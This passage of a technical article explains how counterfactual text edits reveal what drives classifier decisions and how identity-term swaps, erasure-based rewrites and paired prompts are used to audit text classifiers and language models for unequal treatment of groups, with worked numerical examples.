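| xSPELLS | 77% | 91% | 91% | 24 |
| cfGAN | 9% | 3% | 48% | 1 |

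On headlines and film reviews, simple word replacement did as well as the latent-space methods or better, and Growing Net also stayed closer to the original texts. xSPELLS made the largest changes, because a small step in a latent space can lead to a very different sentence. The exception was spam, where xSPELLS changed at least 95% of the labels and Growing Net at most 44% with the two other classifiers tested. Spam messages contain many special characters and informal spellings, which a dictionary handles badly.

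The result applies to short texts, averaging 12 to 21 words, and Delaunay and colleagues left out MiCE because it takes a lot of computation. Their fluency scores are also somewhat suspect, because cfGAN had the best perplexity of the six methods even though it turned the sentence about Polanski into "this is one of shot kingdom intelligence's all".

### What a changed label shows

When an edit changes the label, the cause may be the loss of the old words, the arrival of the new ones or both. Replacing "dull" with "wonderful" in the toy review "dull plot" raises the logit from −2 to 2 and changes the label to "positive". But erasing "dull" without replacing it raises the logit only to −1, so the label stays "negative". One of the four points comes from losing "dull" and three come from gaining "wonderful", so it would be wrong to conclude that "dull" determined the original label.

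Running the classifier on both the text with the gap and the finished edit separates the effect of removing the old word from the effect of adding the new one, as far as the classifier's output on gapped text can be trusted. It also helps to fill the gap with neutral words, because if they change the label too, the old word was probably important.

Being able to add evidence is also the main advantage of edits over erasure. An edit can show what "dull plot" would need for a positive label, which no erasure can. Edits can also expose cues that the original text doesn't contain. An appendix to the preprint of the MiCE paper (2020) describes a question-answering model trained on passages in which the phrase "It is interesting to note that" often stood before the correct answer. The model's accuracy was 84%, the same as without the planted phrase, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the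 problem. But 17.2% of MiCE's edits inserted the phrase. Highlighting words in the original passages could not have revealed the phrase, because those passages didn't contain it.

Even a fluent edit can change the label by exploiting a quirk of the classifier rather than anything sensible it learned. Laugel and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-Hoc Interpretability*, call a counterfactual justified if an unbroken path connects it to real examples from the data. They found a high risk of unjustified counterfactuals on several datasets, and most methods did not distinguish them from justified ones.

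The most useful edits for finding a classifier's faults change its label but would not change a reader's judgment. In one IMDb review full of praise, MiCE changed only the closing score, from 7/10 to 4/10, and the label went from positive to negative. Ross and colleagues then examined 902 small edits and found that MiCE removed high scores unusually often when the target label was negative, and low scores when it was positive. They suspect that the classifier may ignore the rest of a review when it contains a score. Deleting the score from the same review would show whether removing the 7/10 is enough to change the label or whether the 4/10 is also needed.

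## How do these edits help to test a classifier for unfair treatment of groups?

MiCE and similar systems search for any edit that changes the label. In a fairness audit, the auditor instead chooses the edit first, changing only which group of people the text refers to, and then runs the classifier on both versions. If group membership does not affect the correct label, the two outputs should be the same or nearly so.

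### Swapping one identity term for another

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, applied this test to classifiers that predict whether an internet comment is toxic, meaning rude enough to drive people out of a discussion. They call their requirement counterfactual token fairness. A classifier *f* meets it if

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| ≤ *ε*

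for every text *x* and every version *x*′ that exchanges one identity term for another from a fixed list, such as "gay" for "straight". The number *ε* is the largest difference the auditor will accept. To measure how far a classifier falls short on one text, they average the difference over its *k* swapped versions:

gap(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)|

The baseline, a convolutional network trained on Wikipedia comments, gave "Some people are gay" a 0.98 probability of being toxic. Replacing "gay" with "Muslim" lowered the probability to 0.46, with "Jewish" to 0.28, with "Christian" to 0.04 and with "straight" to 0.02. The gap for the original sentence is the average change over these four swaps, 0.78. On short non-toxic comments from another forum, the average gap was 0.140.

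A gap of zero is easy to achieve and can be weak evidence of fairness. Garg and colleagues trained one classifier with a single symbol in place of every listed identity term, so swapping listed terms could not affect its scores. It gave both "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" a toxicity of 0.61, so the scores were equal but too high. On 12 identity terms missing from the training list, its gap was 0.090, against 0.091 for the baseline. They trained another classifier with a penalty whenever a text and its swapped version had different logits. It gave both sentences a much better score of 0.14, but its gap on the missing terms was 0.076.

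Equal outputs on swapped pairs don't guarantee equal error rates. With the strongest penalty, the average gap between identity terms in the share of toxic comments detected rose from 0.082 to 0.112, while the corresponding gap for non-toxic comments fell from 0.084 to 0.041.

### Signs of group membership that no list contains

Word lists omit some words and don't account for the multiple meanings of others. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (Tokpo and Calders, 2023) gives examples from short biographies edited with a widely used dictionary of gendered words. One edit turned a graduate's degrees into "Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy", because "bachelor" and "master" can refer to men. Another changed "Laura" to "Anthony" but left "herself" alone, because the dictionary didn't include that word.

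Indirect signs of a group are harder still to handle. In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) give the examples of a comment about headscarves and one that refers to a Jewish gun-owners' group by its initials. They also point out that a correct swap can leave the topic in place. For example, people rarely write "cisgender athletes" unless they are discussing transgender athletes. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) suggests that personal profiles reveal groups through place names, affiliations, markers of seniority and writing style.

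An attribute classifier can respond to such signs because it learns from whole texts labeled by group. If it is confident that a text is about a woman, something in the text must have made it so, and erasure can find the words responsible. An audit of this kind uses two classifiers with separate jobs:

1. The attribute classifier predicts which group the text refers to.
2. Greedy erasure removes words until that prediction falls below a threshold.
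3. A language model fills the gaps with words that fit the other group.
4. The audited classifier scores the original and the finished edit.

The audited classifier isn't used to choose the words. If it were, the search would find any words that affect its decision, including ones that have nothing to do with the group.

### A worked audit

Suppose a company uses a classifier to screen short biographies for an engineering job, and its output is the probability that the applicant should get an interview. One biography reads "She is a devoted mother and a skilled engineer". An attribute classifier gives it a 0.98 probability of referring to a woman. The probability is 0.93 without "she", 0.55 without "mother" as well, and 0.49 without "devoted" too. The threshold determines which edit comes out:

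| Erase until the probability is below | Words erased | Possible edit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | she | He is a devoted mother and a skilled engineer |
| 0.60 | she, mother | He is a devoted father and a skilled engineer |
| 0.50 | she, mother, devoted | He is a busy father and a skilled engineer |

At 0.95 the search stops too early and produces a contradiction. At 0.50 it also replaces "devoted", which applies equally well to men. An employer might reasonably prefer a devoted person to a busy one, so that edit no longer isolates gender.

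Any threshold from just above 0.55 up to 0.93 would select the same two words as 0.60. The more obvious threshold of 0.50 could make the search continue erasing words unrelated to gender, because an attribute classifier may give 0.55 to a sentence without any sign of gender, for example if slightly more than half of its training texts were about women. It is safer to check the attribute classifier's calibration, run it on some neutral texts, and set the threshold a little above its usual output for them.

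Leave-one-out scores would have missed both words because either one can make up for the loss of the other, like "great" and "wonderful" in the toy review. Erasing either word alone lowers the probability by no more than 0.05, but erasing both lowers it by 0.43.

The audited classifier gives the original biography 0.62 and the clean edit 0.71, a gap of 0.09 in favour of the man. If the company interviews everyone above 0.5, both versions get an interview. If the cut-off is 0.65, only the man's does. An audit should therefore report the direction of the gap, not just its absolute value, and whether the decision changes. In tests on tabular data, *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) found that the share of a decision attributed to protected features was worse than chance at identifying the decisions those features had changed, because it ignored how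 far the score was from the cut-off.

### How published systems find the words

Published systems contain most parts of this audit, but they put them to different uses, and several don't erase anything to find the words.

Tokpo and Calders (2022), in *Text Style Transfer for Bias Mitigation using Masked Language Modeling*, use erasure through LIME. They trained a BERT classifier to separate gendered comments from neutral ones, masked every word with a LIME score above 0.1, and filled the gaps with neutral words. They did this to clean up text rather than to audit a classifier. Their fixed cut-off also differs from a stopping rule, because it doesn't check how the classifier labels the words that remain. In one of their examples, "the man learned his lesson" became "the driver learned his lesson", where "his" still refers to a man. This is the same mistake as stopping at 0.95 in the worked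 audit.

A separate classifier judged 88.1% of their rewritten comments neutral, and the comments had a perplexity of 76.75 (lower means more fluent). An older system that deletes typical words and generates replacements reached 92.3%, but with a perplexity of 363.64. The judging classifier was only 85% accurate, so the difference in success rates is less informative than the difference in fluency.

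Nonsensical edits can also have a high success rate. In a second task, the system tried to rewrite women's reviews to look as if men had written them, and succeeded 43.2% of the time. A version without information about the original content succeeded 84.2% of the time, mostly by replacing the masked words with "pistol".

The closest relative of leave-one-out scoring is the method of Madhavan, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *CFL*. For a token *t*, they calculate

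score(*t*) = average over sentences *s* containing *t* of [*f*(*s*) − average of *f*(*s*′)]

where each *s*′ has a likely alternative in place of *t*. This is erasure by averaging over replacements, repeated across many sentences. In their illustration, a sentence calling a group of people stupid has a toxicity of 0.92. Replacing the name of the group lowers it to 0.88 on average, so the name scores 0.04. Replacing "stupid" lowers it to 0.05, so that word scores 0.87.

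Madhavan and colleagues used these scores to train language models to write less toxic text. The classifiers behind the scores detect abuse, hate and offence, not social groups. Applied to an attribute classifier, the same formula would produce a list of words that usually signal a group, so nobody would have to compile one. But it gives each word one score for all contexts, so "bachelor" would get the same score in the name of a degree as in a description of a man. Their evidence that the scores are robust is also limited. When they changed the model that proposes replacements, only 2% of scores moved by more than 0.2, but the scores they list for words such as "women" and "Muslim" are no higher than 0.11, so a much smaller shift could change those completely.

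*FairFlow* (Tokpo and Calders, 2024) finds the words to swap without erasing any. It starts from a single pair, such as "she" and "he", and collects BERT's internal representations of both words in many sentences. A small classifier learns to tell the two sets apart. Any other word that it places on one side with enough confidence is added to the list of words to swap, and a second network finds that word's counterpart. After swapping the words, the system replaces tokens that look out of place and trains a generator on the corrected texts.

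On biographies, the automatically built dictionary worked about as well as one compiled by hand. It changed the apparent gender in 98.5% of texts, compared with 98.6% for the handmade one, and the text was more fluent, with a lower perplexity (39.9 against 43.5). On online comments the text was again more fluent, but the success rate was 70.7% against 79.0%. Tokpo and Calders conclude that building the dictionary automatically does little harm. That is fair for the biographies, but the loss of eight points on the comments would leave an auditor with many pairs in which the group had not changed.

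Lohia (2022), in *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification*, uses word lists but swaps words in every combination. For example, "She is going to church" yields versions with "he", with "temple" and with both. In a set of online comments, 4.38% had at least one version that changed a logistic regression classifier's label, compared with 3.11% when only one word was swapped at a time. Adding combinations could hardly have lowered the rate, because the larger set of versions includes the smaller one and a comment counts if any version changes the label.

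Lohia then added words that LIME or Anchors identified as important, which raised the rate to 4.41% and 4.52% respectively. LIME involves erasing words, but here it explains the audited classifier rather than an attribute classifier, and the system replaces the words it finds with their opposites. For example, "He is a polite white man" can become "She is a rude black woman". A toxicity classifier should react to "rude", so these additional changes are poor evidence of bias. Some pairs in the word lists have the same problem, such as "god" and "devil" or "holy" and "unholy".

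### Deleting, swapping or rewriting

Fryer and colleagues compared four ways of removing references to Islam from 200 non-toxic comments. They deleted words from a keyword list, swapped those words for Christian equivalents, used Polyjuice, or told the language model LaMDA to "make this not about Muslims". Three of the researchers rated the results without knowing which method had produced them. They counted an edit as good if it was fluent, no longer referred to Islam, deserved the same label as the original and stayed reasonably close to it in meaning. The team also measured how the good edits changed the toxicity score from Perspective API, a public toxicity classifier.

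| Method | Fluent | No reference to Islam | Good edits | Average change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 46.6% | 87.6% | 33.0% | −0.17 |
| Word-list swap | 96.5% | 88.7% | 84.5% | −0.08 |
| Polyjuice | 71.2% | 15.4% | 10.5% | too few to measure |
| LaMDA | 95.7% | 71.1% | 62.3% | −0.15 |

Deletion literally erases words, but the words were chosen by counting frequencies and checking the list by hand, not by erasure scores. The word-list swap produced the most good edits, except on comments about Judaism, sexual orientation and transgender people, where it did about as well as LaMDA on small samples.

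The average changes in toxicity can't be used to rank the methods by how much bias they reveal, because each average includes only good edits and so covers a different set of comments. The methods also test different things. Swapping "Muslim" for "Christian" tests whether the classifier treats the two religions alike, while deleting the word tests whether it reacts to the mention of a religion at all. The smaller change for swaps fits Fryer and colleagues' suspicion that Perspective API treated references to any religion as somewhat toxic.

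The researchers used an attribute classifier to check finished edits rather than to find words. It accepted a rewrite if the predicted probability of a reference to the group was below 0.5. Raters still found a reference to Islam in more than a quarter of LaMDA's edits. In about half of the failures the researchers examined on the four topics, LaMDA's list of attempts contained an acceptable rewrite further down. A better-tuned threshold might have picked some of those.

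### Audits of language models

Recent audits apply the same idea to language models that make decisions or give advice. Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, tested five models on emergency triage, where the model rates on a five-level scale how urgently a patient needs care. They took real hospital records, added invented first names, and made a second version of each with a different gender and name. Across 9,346 pairs, the share in which the two versions got different ratings ranged from 9.9% for GPT-4.1-Nano to 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super.

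A classifier can change many ratings without consistently disadvantaging one group. DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the female version as less urgent 2.15 times as often as the male version. Nemotron changed far more ratings, but its ratio was 0.92, so it rated the male version as less urgent slightly more often. Most of its changes cancelled out, which suggests instability more than a preference for either gender. Instability is still a serious fault in triage, but it needs a different remedy than a consistent bias does.

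Young and Matthews also tested two models by changing the stated gender and the name separately. With DeepSeek, changing only the stated gender produced a ratio of 1.57. With Gemini-3-Flash, the same edit produced a ratio of 1.00, and women fared worse only when the name changed too. An audit that changed only the gender word would have missed this disadvantage.

The gap in a single probability no longer works as a measure when the output is free text. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) requires similar behaviour instead of identical wording, and compares features of the answers such as their conclusions, recommendations and tone. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) uses paired prompts to compare the advice that models give to people of different identities.

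### When the correct label should change

Some swaps change a text's meaning. Garg and colleagues give the pair "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". Only the first is a common insult, so a classifier that scores them equally has made a mistake that can hurt the group the test is supposed to protect. Garg and colleagues also looked at 83 toxic comments that the baseline had caught and the classifier with the strongest penalty had missed. In 27 of them, the toxicity depended on which group the comment named.

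Researchers can leave out pairs in which the swap changes the correct answer. Garg and colleagues concentrated on non-toxic comments, where they expected fewer such pairs, and Fryer and colleagues used only non-toxic originals. This filter is imperfect, since replacing "black power" with "white power" can make a harmless comment toxic. Young and Matthews excluded pregnancy-related visits and 22 other cases tied to one sex. But whether a patient's sex should affect the urgency of, say, chest pain is a medical question that swapping words cannot answer.

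People can also check the pairs directly, ideally without seeing the classifier's scores. *UNMASK* (2026) uses edits written by a language model to test classifiers for shortcuts. A human reviewer examined 100 of these edits that had passed an automatic check. The original label was still correct for 49 of 50 online comments and 45 of 50 pairs from a task like SNLI. An error rate of 2% to 10% is tolerable when a quarter of decisions change, but it could account for all of a result like Lohia's 4.38%.

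### Clumsy text and borrowed stereotypes

A gap may also come from the wording of the edit. If a screening classifier gives "He is a devoted mother" a low score, the cause may be the contradiction rather than gender. Fluent edits reduce this problem but don't remove it, because any rewording can change the probability a little. The best remedy is a control edit that changes about as many words but keeps the group, such as "She is a devoted mum and a skilled engineer". If that version scores 0.70, the gap of 0.09 in the worked audit is almost no evidence of a gender effect. If it scores 0.62 or 0.63, the gap is much harder to dismiss. For language models, running the same text twice is also a useful check, though it measures only random variation, not sensitivity to wording.

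The attribute classifier can introduce bias. If it has learned to associate "nurse" with women, erasure will remove the word, and the edit may turn a nurse into a surgeon. A different decision from the audited classifier would then be justified. When Tokpo and Calders tried to make women's reviews look male, their method changed "worth the extra money to stay here" to "worth the damn money to eat here". The edit reflects a belief about how men write, and it also changes the topic from staying to eating.

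Someone therefore has to read the erased words and separate those that state the group, such as "she" and "mother", from those that merely occur more often with it, such as "devoted". The second kind is still worth testing, because a classifier can disadvantage women by penalising words that women use more. But the two kinds should be edited separately and the gap measured for each, because otherwise it is impossible to tell whether the classifier reacted to gender or to a change in content.

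### Finding no gap

An audit can find unequal treatment only if its edits change the words that cause it. Suppose a variant of the toy film classifier subtracts 2 from the logit when "actress" is present. Swapping "she" for "he" never changes the output, so a test limited to pronouns would find no gap. But the classifier gives "great cast, wonderful actress" a probability of 0.622 and "great cast, wonderful actor" 0.924.

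Barach describes this imbalance for hiring decisions. When an audit flags a decision, the outcome did change once the protected features were neutral, but the audit misses features that nobody thought to include. Removing the group from the input can also give false reassurance. When Young and Matthews removed name, age and gender from the records, the share of Gemini's ratings that changed fell from 11.7% to 0.5%, close to the 0.4% they measured when repeating the same input. The two versions of each record differed only in name and gender, so removing both left practically identical texts. The result shows that the blinding worked as intended, but not that the model would ignore other signs of gender in the records.

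Some texts can't be edited naturally to change the group, because references to it appear throughout the story. Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024), in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, instead change the group in the classifier's internal representation of the text. Saillenfest (2026), in *MUtE*, extends this method to remove the group altogether and to generate edited texts. The method handles cases that word swaps can't, but the changed representation is a list of numbers that people can't read, so they can't check directly that only the group has changed.

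In practice, testers who use ordinary edits can try more kinds of signs of group membership, include identity terms that the developers didn't train on, compare error rates between groups, and state how far the result applies. For example, if no decision changes in 300 randomly chosen pairs, they can say with 95% confidence that the true rate of changes is below 1% for that kind of edit on that kind of text.
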